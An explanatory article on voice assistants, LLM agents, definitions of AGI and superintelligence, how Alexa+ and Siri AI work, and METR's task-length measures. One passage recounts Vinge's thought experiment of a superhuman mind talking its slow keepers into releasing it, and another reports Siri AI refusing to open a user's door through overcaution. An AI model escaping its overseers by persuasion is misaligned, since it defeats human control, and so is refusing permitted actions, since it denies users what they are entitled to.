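# From voice assistants to superintelligence: the stages in between and the disruption they bring

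## What voice assistants, general AI and superintelligence are

A voice assistant is a consumer product, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, that answers spoken requests or carries them out through connected apps and devices. Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many accounts of AI place the two on a single scale, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, between them.

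Researchers disagree most about the middle of that line, where they dispute what AGI means and whether the systems on sale in 2026 already qualify. Even if they agreed, they would still have to find out how many people use those systems and how that use has affected jobs, security or public institutions.

### Assistants, language models and agents

Older voice assistants typically respond to a one-sentence request, such as "Set a timer for ten minutes", with a single action. Newer versions can handle less specific requests. Digital Trends' *Siri AI is finally here with iOS 27* gives the example of a user asking about a restaurant that a friend once mentioned in a message. Siri AI, the version of Siri that Apple released in September 2026, can search the messages on the phone and bring up the details.

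The newer assistants run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow. They then train it further to follow instructions. Given "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write something longer, it makes a prediction, adds the result to the text and predicts again. The same model can produce a translation, a summary of a contract or a computer program this way. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa+ both run on LLMs. Amazon launched Alexa+ in 2025 using models from the AI company Anthropic alongside its own Nova models, according to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade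 you should know about*.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. In a hypothetical example from Engadget, Alexa+ arranges concert tickets, a table for dinner, a ride and a dessert order for the return home. The LLM in such a system writes commands to other software as well as sentences to the user. The software's replies are added to the text the model uses to predict its next step. If the restaurant has no table at seven, the agent must try another hour or restaurant and check that dinner still ends before the concert starts, whereas setting a timer requires no such replanning. Many early users of Alexa+ found they had to double-check its work.

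These categories can overlap in one product. Alexa+ is a voice assistant because people talk to it, but it also contains LLMs and acts as an agent when it books something on a user's behalf.

### Narrow, general and super

AI is usually divided into narrow intelligence, general intelligence and superintelligence, the three levels set out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026).

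Narrow AI performs only a limited set of tasks. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that may beat any human player but still be unable to generate an image.

The "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to breadth. A system might take over a bookkeeper's desk job, move to customer complaints after half a year, and later move to planning deliveries, each time with the manuals and few weeks of guidance that a new colleague would get. If it handled every move about as well as a capable person, it would have that breadth.

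Definitions of AGI differ over which part of that story matters. Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into four families. The first counts the tasks that a system can already do at a human level. The second requires that it can learn whatever a person can learn, given reasonable experience. The third lists necessary abilities, such as planning, memory and social understanding, and the fourth looks for a single mechanism that would produce all the abilities. The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. An LLM may do very well on a count of tasks because its training text covered them, but still fail the bookkeeper's transfer if it retains nothing of what its colleagues showed it last month.

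*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in 2025 by defining it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), however, there is no agreed definition, and many of the proposed ones come from companies that sell the models and are closely tied to the features of those companies' own products. A claim that AGI is near or already here therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term.

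Superintelligence has a more stable meaning. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as an intellect far superior to humanity in all the domains that matter in practice, including scientific creativity, social skill and general wisdom. "Far superior" can mean two things, which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). One is "weak superhumanity", a mind of roughly human quality that runs much faster. Vinge compared it to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute the keepers had, and Vinge expected that, given enough of those years, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to release.

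"Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If the answer is no, faster hardware alone cannot make a system strongly superhuman. Vinge admitted that he could not describe such a mind, and he thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

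### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The idea that machines might pass quickly from human-level intelligence to something far above it goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

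The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task by definition beats them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement without much more effort than the last one took, and a design changes nothing until somebody has made the chips and run the experiments. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, progress slows down. Good showed how an explosion could begin but left open whether it would continue and how fast. Only evidence from AI research can settle those questions.

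Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was closer about how it would be built, expecting "vast artificial neural circuitry". LLMs are neural networks, though none is ultraintelligent in his sense.

Vinge considered what the intelligence explosion would look like to humans. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates the idea's first appearance in print to the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He developed it more fully in his 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. Vinge applied the word to the point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world because minds greater than theirs were driving events. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity"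 in human history, in a conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam later paraphrased. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress going ever faster, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

Vinge took his example from his own trade, science fiction. Writers who extrapolate carefully from known technology could once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future. Vinge reported that their most diligent extrapolations now hit an "opaque wall" in the near future, since nobody can write a convincing plot for characters much cleverer than the author.

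Vinge said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so a few years of his window remain. He also thought it might never come. If engineers could not automate increasingly complex hardware design, performance curves would level off, and people would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". Besides AI, he thought that computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain could bring the event about.

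Writers often use AGI, superintelligence and Good's ultraintelligence interchangeably, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes as confusing. Superintelligence is also distinct from an intelligence explosion and a singularity. It is a level of ability, whereas an intelligence explosion is one process by which machines might reach it, and a singularity is a claim about how little anyone could predict or control once change became that fast. Human engineers might instead reach superintelligence over decades, without an explosion.

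### Why three levels are too few

The three-part division has a different weakness when applied to present-day AI. O'Neill and colleagues write that most experts class present-day AI, such as Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT, as narrow. They cite no survey of experts, and the only reference in that sentence is to researchers who disagree. Still, the classification is easy to find elsewhere. *AI Narrative Breakdown* puts every existing system, from Go programs to LLMs, in the narrow class.

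O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as a system that can perform a single function at human level or better. A chess program fits this definition, but ChatGPT hardly does. Kriuk points out that one modern language model can translate, summarise, answer questions, write code and do hundreds of other jobs. Calling it narrow because it "only does language", Kriuk argues, stretches the idea of a single domain until it means nothing.

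O'Neill and colleagues also report scores on the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers ten cognitive domains. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has used both in ChatGPT, and the grouping classes both as "narrow", so a system can double its score on a test of general ability without leaving the bottom level. The overall percentage also doesn't show how uneven the results were. The models did well in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poorly in long-term memory storage and speed, a profile that the paper calls "jagged".

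Kriuk tries to keep the word "narrow" useful by redefining it. He calls a system narrow in a given setting if a person has to adapt it from outside whenever the setting changes. An LLM that needs new prompts or further training for each new job is then mostly narrow, however much it can do. This definition usefully separates ability from independence, which can rise at different rates. But it does little to distinguish ChatGPT from an old voice assistant unless someone measures how much human adjustment each needs. Kriuk allows for such degrees, but once systems are compared by degree, the three categories add very little.

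Other scholars place the same systems one category higher. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they weigh the evidence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the leading LLMs meet the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine because very few humans reach it. One reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that for many readers means much more than flexible competence.

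So one group of academics considers ChatGPT narrow and another considers it generally intelligent, though the two could agree on every test result. They disagree about whether the definition should include lasting memory and learning on the job. A system's particular strengths and gaps are more useful than the label for predicting how it will affect an office or a profession, and researchers have since proposed finer scales to record them.

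### What a system can do, who uses it, and what has changed

Chen and colleagues distinguish intelligence from profitability, and they don't treat greater autonomy as greater intelligence. Even if they are right, we can't conclude anything about the economy from their argument. Public debate constantly merges three separate questions: what a system can do in a test, how widely people use it, and what has changed in the world as a result.

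In a hypothetical case, a model books flights and hotels correctly in almost every trial of a test, its maker offers it to a few thousand customers, and the number of working travel agents doesn't change. These facts are compatible because each rests on different evidence: a success rate for the test, a count of users and the bookings they hand over, and employment figures for the trade. The employment figures are the hardest to interpret because recessions, fashions and ordinary booking websites also affect travel agents' work. An analyst therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the model before judging whether it affected employment.

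The product in the illustration has a real counterpart. Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reported in October on a collaboration between Alexa+ and the travel company eDreams ODIGEO. A launch like this makes a service available, but testing is needed to show how often it gets a family to the right airport. Any effect on travel agents will take much longer to appear.

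People may be unable to use a capable assistant for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology. In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union with that year's software, though it would come to Macs there. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute, blaming the EU's Digital Markets Act and saying that regulators accepted none of its proposed solutions. The delay meant that an iPhone owner in Paris could not use an assistant available to one in New York, a difference that testing the software would not reveal.

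The number of people who use an assistant also doesn't show how much it changes what they do. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) gives that figure for the previous twelve months, up from 350 million at the end of July. Alexa for Shopping, formerly Rufus, is the shopping assistant on Amazon's site and app, not the speaker. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use it spend 50% more than those who do not. This doesn't show that the assistant caused the extra spending, because people who shop a lot on Amazon have more occasions to try it. Amazon's revenue from its online stores grew by only 2% in the same quarter, against 10% a year earlier, but this doesn't isolate the assistant's effect either, because the company had moved its Prime Day sale out of the quarter. To measure that effect, Amazon would have to offer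 the assistant to some customers at random, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups spend.

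## How Siri and Alexa work, and where they fail

Someone planning a dinner might say to a smart speaker, "Book a table for four on Friday and text Eric." This involves two tasks, and the text depends on the booking because Eric needs to know where and when to go. The request also leaves out the restaurant and the time, which a human assistant would ask about. The older Alexa, Alexa+ and Siri AI each handle the request differently and fail at different points.

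### The older Alexa, step by step

Software on an Echo speaker checks incoming sound for the wake word, "Alexa", and when it detects the word, sends the speech that follows to Amazon's servers. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, explains the design of the Alexa Skills Kit, a set of tools that let outside developers add "skills" to Alexa, much as they add apps to a phone. By November 2017, developers had built more than 25,000 skills.

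The servers first turned the sound into text. The speech recogniser scored possible word sequences on which speech sounds the audio might contain, which words those sounds might form and which words tend to follow one another, and chose the sequence with the best combined score. Its model of word order had a general part and a part specific to the skill in use. With a restaurant skill open, the phrases the developer expected would raise the score of "table for four" above that of similar-sounding nonsense.

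Alexa also had to work out which skill the customer wanted. Customers could open a skill by name and then give a command, or do both in one sentence, as in "Ask Table Finder to book a table for four on Friday" (Table Finder is a made-up example). The one-sentence form worked only for skills the customer had already enabled.

The next step was to turn the sentence into an intent with slots. An intent is the action that the user wants, and slots are the details which that action needs. Kumar and colleagues compare the pair to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. A restaurant skill might define an intent for booking, and the first half of the dinner request would then become:

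`BookTable(party size = 4, date = Friday, time = unknown)`

The developer wrote sample sentences with gaps in them, such as "book a table for {party size} on {date}". One part of the system matched requests against these samples exactly, so any phrasing the developer had listed was certain to work. For all other requests, a statistical part marked the words that looked like slot values, classified the whole sentence as one of the skill's intents, and then converted the values into a standard form, so that "Friday" became a calendar date.

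The statistical part had very little training data, since a developer might supply only a few dozen sentences. Suppose 45 of them were ways to book a table and five were ways to cancel. A model trained on those proportions would treat bookings as nine times as likely as cancellations, even though the developer had only thought of more ways to phrase a booking. Amazon's default setting therefore gave every intent equal weight in training, here one half each. Amazon also supplied lists of related words, which helped a model treat an unfamiliar restaurant name like the names it had seen.

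Alexa could ask for missing details. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a customer asks for a cab, and Alexa asks where to and checks that "Portland" means Portland, Oregon. For the dinner request, it would ask for a time. Alexa then sent the completed intent to the developer's web service, which made the booking and returned a sentence for Alexa to read aloud.

### Where the request breaks

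This procedure could not handle "and text Eric". The skill's software matched each request to one of the skill's own intents, and a booking intent has no slot for a text message. The customer couldn't use Alexa's built-in functions either, because Amazon ran each skill in a sandbox, which cut her off from the rest of Alexa until the skill finished. She would have had to book the table, wait for the skill to close, say "Alexa" again, and dictate a text to Eric with the restaurant and time.

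Amazon sandboxed skills so that a badly made one would not spoil the functions that already worked. Kumar and colleagues admit that this made skills harder to reach and conversation less natural, and that the simple dialogue system had limits.

Better speech recognition would not have solved the problem. A developer could have written an intent for "book and text", but customers would also want to book and email, or book and add the date to a calendar. With 20 possible actions, there are 380 ordered pairs of different actions, and requests for three actions at once would add many more combinations.

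The older Siri had a similar weakness. Pixel Envy, a blog by the technology writer Nick Heer, described it as a fairly standard command system whose limits users could discover only by trying something and failing. Siri handled commands within those limits well. In a test by the investment firm Loup Ventures, reported by Cult of Mac, it correctly carried out 93% of commands such as calls, texts and calendar entries, compared with 86% for Google Assistant and 69% for Alexa. But it did badly with requests outside its limits. In an earlier Loup Ventures test, reported by MacRumors (2018), Siri on Apple's HomePod speaker correctly answered 52.3% of 782 questions on five subjects. As late as January 2025, it could name the winners of only 20 of the 58 Super Bowls, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri failed super-easy Super Bowl test, getting 38 out of 58 wrong*.

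People adjusted their habits to what worked. In March 2025, a TidBITS writer trusted Siri with lights, timers, reminders and music, and had given up on everything else (TidBITS, 2025). *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) lists almost the same few uses.

### The same request in Alexa+

In Alexa+, a language model processes the whole sentence and selects the actions to take, so developers don't have to anticipate a request that combines booking and texting. Amazon describes the main parts but not their exact order for a given request. The dinner request would go through them roughly as follows.

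Alexa's router first chooses an Amazon or Anthropic model to suit the job, since turning on a lamp needs much less computation than planning an evening. Amazon built the router because customers expect Alexa to be fast, and there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The chosen model then uses what Amazon (2025) calls "experts", which are groups of systems, capabilities, instructions and APIs for a particular type of task. Despite the name, an expert is not a person and need not be a separate AI. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program accepts from another. For the dinner, the model would use the commands for a reservation service such as OpenTable to search for a table for four on Friday. Once the service replies, the model can ask the customer to choose between seven and half past eight, and then send a second command to book. When it writes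 the message to Eric, it already has the confirmed restaurant and time.

Amazon used a nearly identical example at launch, in which Alexa+ reserves lunch at a favourite restaurant and texts the plan to a friend. The example shows what Amazon designed the product to do, but not how often it succeeds.

Amazon built Alexa+ to operate websites as a person would, for businesses that have no suitable API. In Amazon's example, a customer asks for an oven repair, and Alexa+ goes to the home-services site Thumbtack, finds a repairer, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back without supervision. Using websites lets Alexa+ do much more, but they are harder to use reliably than APIs. A booking API has a labelled field for the date, whereas on a web page the model has to find the right box, which may move when the site is redesigned.

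The new design also makes a new kind of mistake possible. When a sentence fitted no intent, the older Alexa could only apologise or ask again. A language model can almost always produce a plausible next step, even if it is the wrong one. It might text the Eric from work instead of the Eric who is coming to dinner, or tell him dinner is at half past seven before the restaurant has confirmed. Amazon concedes that language models can be unpredictable, often give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up. For factual questions, it uses grounding, which means supplying the model with current information from sources such as news agencies. This helps Alexa+ answer questions about the news, but not work out which Eric the customer means.

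Amazon says there are over 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. The figure counts devices, and one household may own several, so it doesn't show how many people use Alexa+ or how many let it book anything. By July 2026 the company offered Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and Canada, and in early access in eight other countries. It costs $19.99 a month but is free with Amazon Prime, so the number of people with access will also overstate the number who chose it.

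Amazon counts Alexa for Shopping users separately from Alexa+ users, but the two services are easy to confuse because its product page presents the shopping assistant as part of Alexa+.

### What runs Siri AI

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in 2024 and then delayed it repeatedly. According to SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, the company paid $250 million to customers who had bought iPhones for it. Poor reliability seems to have contributed to the delays. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a report of internal remarks at Apple that the unfinished features worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time. He considered that rate unacceptable for a consumer product. Siri AI was released in beta with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, and owners of compatible iPhones had to join a waiting list to get it.

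Besides a language model, Siri AI relies on a "system orchestrator", which Apple (2026) says connects it to the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of what is on the device, and to an App Toolbox for actions in apps. The index supplies what Apple calls personal context, such as a flight number in an email. Siri AI can also use what is on the screen. If someone looking at a cinema booking says "Add this to calendar", it takes the film and time from the page.

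Apple's technical account lists five models behind these features. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. A parameter is a number in the model that training adjusts.

| Model | Where it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General work with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation and other harder local tasks, with 20 billion parameters |
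| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's chips | Most requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On servers with Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

It is hard to fit a capable model into a phone. Assuming one byte per parameter, the 20-billion-parameter model would fill 20 gigabytes of working memory, more than most phones have. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also stores photos and apps. Flash is too slow to load new parameters for every word, so a small part of the model processes the request and selects which parameters to load. Between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. The selection can change while the model generates its response, but Apple reduces the data read from flash by keeping a large shared portion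 of the model permanently loaded.

Harder requests go to servers under a system Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it doesn't store personal data sent there or let anyone see it, and that outside experts can check this. The dinner request needs several tools, and Apple assigns that sort of work to AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

Press accounts differ on Google's role in the new Siri. The Indian Express' *Apple’s Siri got an AI brain transplant* says Google's AI powers it, while *Siri AI Hands On* says Gemini, Google's family of models, helps power Apple's underlying model. Apple's wording is more limited. It says it custom-built the five models "in collaboration with Google" and worked with Google and Nvidia to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centres. Apple trained the models on TPUs, chips designed by Google.

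So Google helped develop the models, designed the chips used to train them and hosts the most capable one. Apple's account never mentions Gemini, and it does not explain which parts of the models Google made or whether Apple started from a Google model. It says the models run only on devices and on Private Cloud Compute. If that is right, Siri AI does not send a customer's question to Google's own Gemini service, even when the computer answering it is in a Google building.

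### What the tests found

Apple's own tests show clear improvement over its earlier models. Its in-house graders compared answers from AFM 3 Cloud with those from the 2025 server model and preferred the new model's on 64.7% of prompts and the old one's on 8.7%. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with its text answers. But all these comparisons are between Apple models, so they don't show how Siri AI compares with Alexa+ or ChatGPT. They also grade single answers, so they don't measure whether the assistant can complete a task such as booking a restaurant table for four.

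Most evidence about how well assistants complete whole tasks comes from reviewers, each testing on their own phone with their own mail and messages. This evidence is anecdotal, so success rates calculated from it would mean little, but the reviewers agree on many points.

Informal testers were most impressed when Siri AI found things. The technology journalist David Pogue ran the largest of these tests, giving the finished version 125 requests. He summed up the result with an opinion, "so much better than you think", rather than a success rate. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) broadly agrees with him, and notes that the failures suggest weak connections with some apps, including Apple's own Health app.

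Pogue (2026) followed up with *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, a log of his requests from one trip to Texas. Siri AI gave him his flight details and hotel membership number, and worked out from his old photos which barbecue restaurant he had visited in Austin. It couldn't find his picture with Apple's Tim Cook, whom he had never labelled in his photo library. When he asked for the nearest food, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building. Pogue says he picked a hectic day to show Siri AI's potential, so the log is a poor guide to an average day.

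Other users report similar successes with vague requests. podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, asked whether she had ever donated to a particular app, and Siri AI found the thank-you email within a second or two. SlashGear's reviewer said Siri AI worked more often than not on an early beta, though it made plenty of mistakes. Each device first had to finish indexing his data, which took a couple of days on a phone he left plugged in and over a week on a tablet.

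Siri AI can also complete several steps in a row if they stay within the phone. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* set five tasks and scored each out of five. One task was to find the tickets for the reviewer's next concert, put the date in the calendar and set a reminder for the day before. Siri AI did all of it and got full marks, while ChatGPT's voice mode, which has no access to the phone's calendar, could not. Siri AI got only three for conversation, because it answered a simple question with a long block of text in a stilted voice.

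Problems start when a task involves another company. In June 2026 Heer asked the first test version of the new Siri to book a table at a named restaurant for the following evening, but it couldn't. Sometimes it suggested calling the restaurant or adding the dinner to his calendar, and other times it added the event and offered to make the call. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* compares this with a 2010 demonstration of the original Siri, before Apple bought the company behind it. Heer judged the new Siri the best that Apple had released and "almost as good" as the 2010 demonstration.

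Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView* reports a similar result from a comparison in autumn 2026. One of its reviewers easily ordered a pizza through Uber Eats on an Amazon Echo Show 8 with Alexa+, while Siri AI on Apple's HomeView, a rival home display, offered to phone instead. Siri AI also couldn't book an Uber or continue a complex task in the background. The article adds that the reviewer Joanna Stern saw it struggle with household tasks that had several steps. On an iPhone, though, Siri AI found well-rated restaurants within a budget and drafted a message listing their addresses and best dishes.

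On this evidence, Siri AI would probably write to Eric without much trouble but leave the customer to make the booking. Alexa+ has the connections to do both, but ordering one pizza doesn't show that it would arrange the dinner correctly. None of the reviewers tested both assistants on the same large set of tasks.

Several users also found that simple tasks had become slower or less dependable. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the software "really capable" but waits several seconds for it to pause audio. Podfeet finds it hit or miss on the long walks where she used to rely on Siri. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* reports that sometimes no device replies, or the wrong one does. These are the tasks that the older assistants did best, so a rebuilt assistant can be more capable overall and still disappoint someone who only wants to pause audio.

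### Why the assistants trail the strongest models

Alexa+ can use Anthropic's models, and Apple had Google's help with Siri, but neither assistant does everything the strongest models can do in other products. This is partly because of the conditions in which an assistant must work.

Reply time matters more when people speak than when they type. Someone who gives a chatbot a hard problem can come back later, but someone talking to a voice assistant in the kitchen expects an answer in a second or two. If a task takes five commands in a row and each takes two seconds, the customer waits ten seconds, perhaps in silence. Amazon's router reduces the wait by choosing a faster model where it can, so the customer may not always get the most capable one.

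Cost is another reason to limit the computation used for each request. Amazon charges a flat price, or nothing extra to Prime members, so it pays for any additional computation itself. If an average request cost one cent to process, a household making 30 requests a day would use about $9 of computing a month, nearly half of the full subscription price. A task that required dozens of model calls could cost far more than a request to turn on a light. Apple avoids server costs when the phone does the work, but the phone can hold only a small model.

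The companies also have to support the devices that people already own. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model runs only on its most capable hardware, and less capable devices have to use a 3-billion-parameter model or a server. Other limits come from how devices work together. Tom's Guide, citing Engadget, reports that Siri AI on the HomeView falls back on general knowledge when the owner's iPhone is out of range, so it can explain how to roast a chicken but not when the guests are coming.

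What an assistant can do depends partly on which software it has permission to control. MacStories argues that Siri AI can do more for most people on their devices than a cleverer chatbot, because only Apple controls the operating system and can connect Siri to all of it. But Apple doesn't control a restaurant's booking system. The restaurant or its reservation service has to accept commands from Siri, and it may prefer customers to open its own app. A more intelligent model would not remove this obstacle, though one that could operate websites might get round it.

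Finally, a mistake with a household device, such as switching on an oven, can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat window, which a person can ignore. Amazon likewise accepts some unpredictability in chat but not in the control of household devices. Even at an 80% success rate, the upper figure in the report that Willison quoted, a household that made ten requests a day would see two of them fail.

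The obvious safeguard is for the assistant to ask before acting, as Siri AI did when it offered to phone Heer's restaurant. Each question makes the assistant safer but a little less useful, and an assistant can also fail by being too cautious. According to Tom's Guide, Siri AI once recognised Stern's face but refused to open her front door.

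## From answering requests to completing long tasks alone

An assistant can book a table and text a friend in a few steps, and a person can check the result in seconds. Finding out why an online shop charges some customers twice might take a hundred steps, and the right choice at each step depends on earlier results. The shop's owner would save little time if she had to approve every step. To hand over the whole job, she needs an agent that can notice its own mistakes and tell when it has finished.

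### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The language model writes commands, and a second program, called a scaffold, runs them and returns the results to the model. In the hypothetical double-charging job, the loop might go as follows.

The goal is the owner's request plus any limits she sets, such as a ban on issuing refunds. The scaffold keeps the goal in the text the model processes, so the model can still take account of it when choosing its fortieth action. The older Alexa had little need for this because it usually handled a request with one action.

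The model turns the goal into a tentative plan: search the payment records for double charges, find what they have in common, reproduce the fault, change the code and run the shop's tests. Unlike an Alexa skill, an agent can plan a job that no developer foresaw.

The model then makes a tool call, which is a command to another program. This command searches the shop's database for every pair of equal charges within a minute. The database returns 200 cases, all from phones. After the scaffold adds this result to the text, the model can base its next step on the shop's records rather than on what usually goes wrong in online shops.

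The model's next hypothesis is that impatient customers are tapping the payment button twice. It changes the code so that the button works only once, and runs the tests. One fails, because customers who pay partly with a gift card have to press the button a second time. In the correction step, the agent reads the error message, undoes its first repair and makes the server reject duplicate charges instead. A consumer assistant that hits an obstacle often hands the problem back to the user, as Siri AI did when it offered to phone the restaurant.

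Finally, the agent has to stop. If it stops too early, customers keep paying twice, and if it carries on too long, it may damage code that worked. A scaffold can also limit how long the agent runs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests in which the agent can work only until it uses up its allowance of time or tokens. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

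Correcting errors matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 100-step task that requires every step to be right in only 37% of attempts (0.99^100). If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it will finish 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

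### Using a computer as a person does

Many workplace programs don't accept written commands from other software. To operate them, an agent needs computer use, in which the scaffold gives the model a picture of the screen and the model replies with mouse clicks and keystrokes. In principle, this would let an agent use almost any program that an office worker can.

In practice, visual computer use has been one of the models' weaker abilities. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. By that ratio, an agent that could handle a four-hour programming job could handle only about two to six minutes of visual computer work.

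OSWorld 2.0 is a standard set of tasks for testing agents that operate a computer. In June 2026 the full completion rate was 20.6%. Later scores give partial credit, so they aren't comparable. For example, if an agent fills in only nine of the ten fields of an expense claim, the employee doesn't get paid. The agent might still score 90% with partial credit, but it scores zero under full completion.

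### What an agent remembers

A hundred-step job also requires memory. Most of an agent's working memory is its context window, the text that the model can process at once. In the double-charging job, the window holds the owner's request, the plan, the commands and their results. The model can use anything in the window immediately, and can pick up a new pattern from a few examples there. But payment records are long, and the window has a fixed size. When it fills up, the scaffold has to drop or summarise older text, and the summary may leave out that the agent has already tried disabling the button. The next job starts with a new window.

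Notes stored in a file last longer. Before it stops, the agent might write, "Gift-card customers press the button twice, so test both kinds of payment." The scaffold can copy that file into the new context window at the start of the next job.

An agent's system can also store information in the model's weights, or parameters. Training on thousands of repair jobs can make a model better at repairs even without written notes. Developers normally do this training before they release a model, and the weights then stay fixed while customers use it. An agent that has worked for the shop all year therefore has the same weights as one that started this morning, unless the developer has released a new version.

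Notes can do only part of what learning does. An agent with a good file can avoid last month's mistake, but only if it wrote down the right lesson, and on every job it must again find that lesson when it matters and apply it correctly. Much of what people learn at work also can't be put in a note. A programmer who has spent a year repairing payment systems works faster and often senses that a piece of code is wrong before she can explain why. Her colleague wouldn't acquire that skill by reading a note that warns about suspicious payment code.

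Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares today's leading models to consultants a company can hire only once each. Each consultant can read what the previous ones did, but can do only a limited amount of work before a new one takes over. A good handover file may be all an agent needs for a repair that takes an afternoon, but it is a poor substitute for experience in a job that lasts for months.

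Changing a model's weights after each job would be closer to how people learn, but training on a badly chosen lesson can make the model worse at other things. The owner also could not find and delete that lesson as she could a line in a file.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Researchers need a measure of task length to compare agents on long jobs. METR uses the time a skilled person would take. Counting steps wouldn't work, because a better agent may need fewer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

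METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses an estimate for tasks where it has no reliable human time. Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

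The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March review of its statistics, and it can be written more simply as:

`success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)`

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and the success rate is one half. This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, drawn against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The horizon at any other success rate, p, then follows from the same two numbers:

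`horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)`

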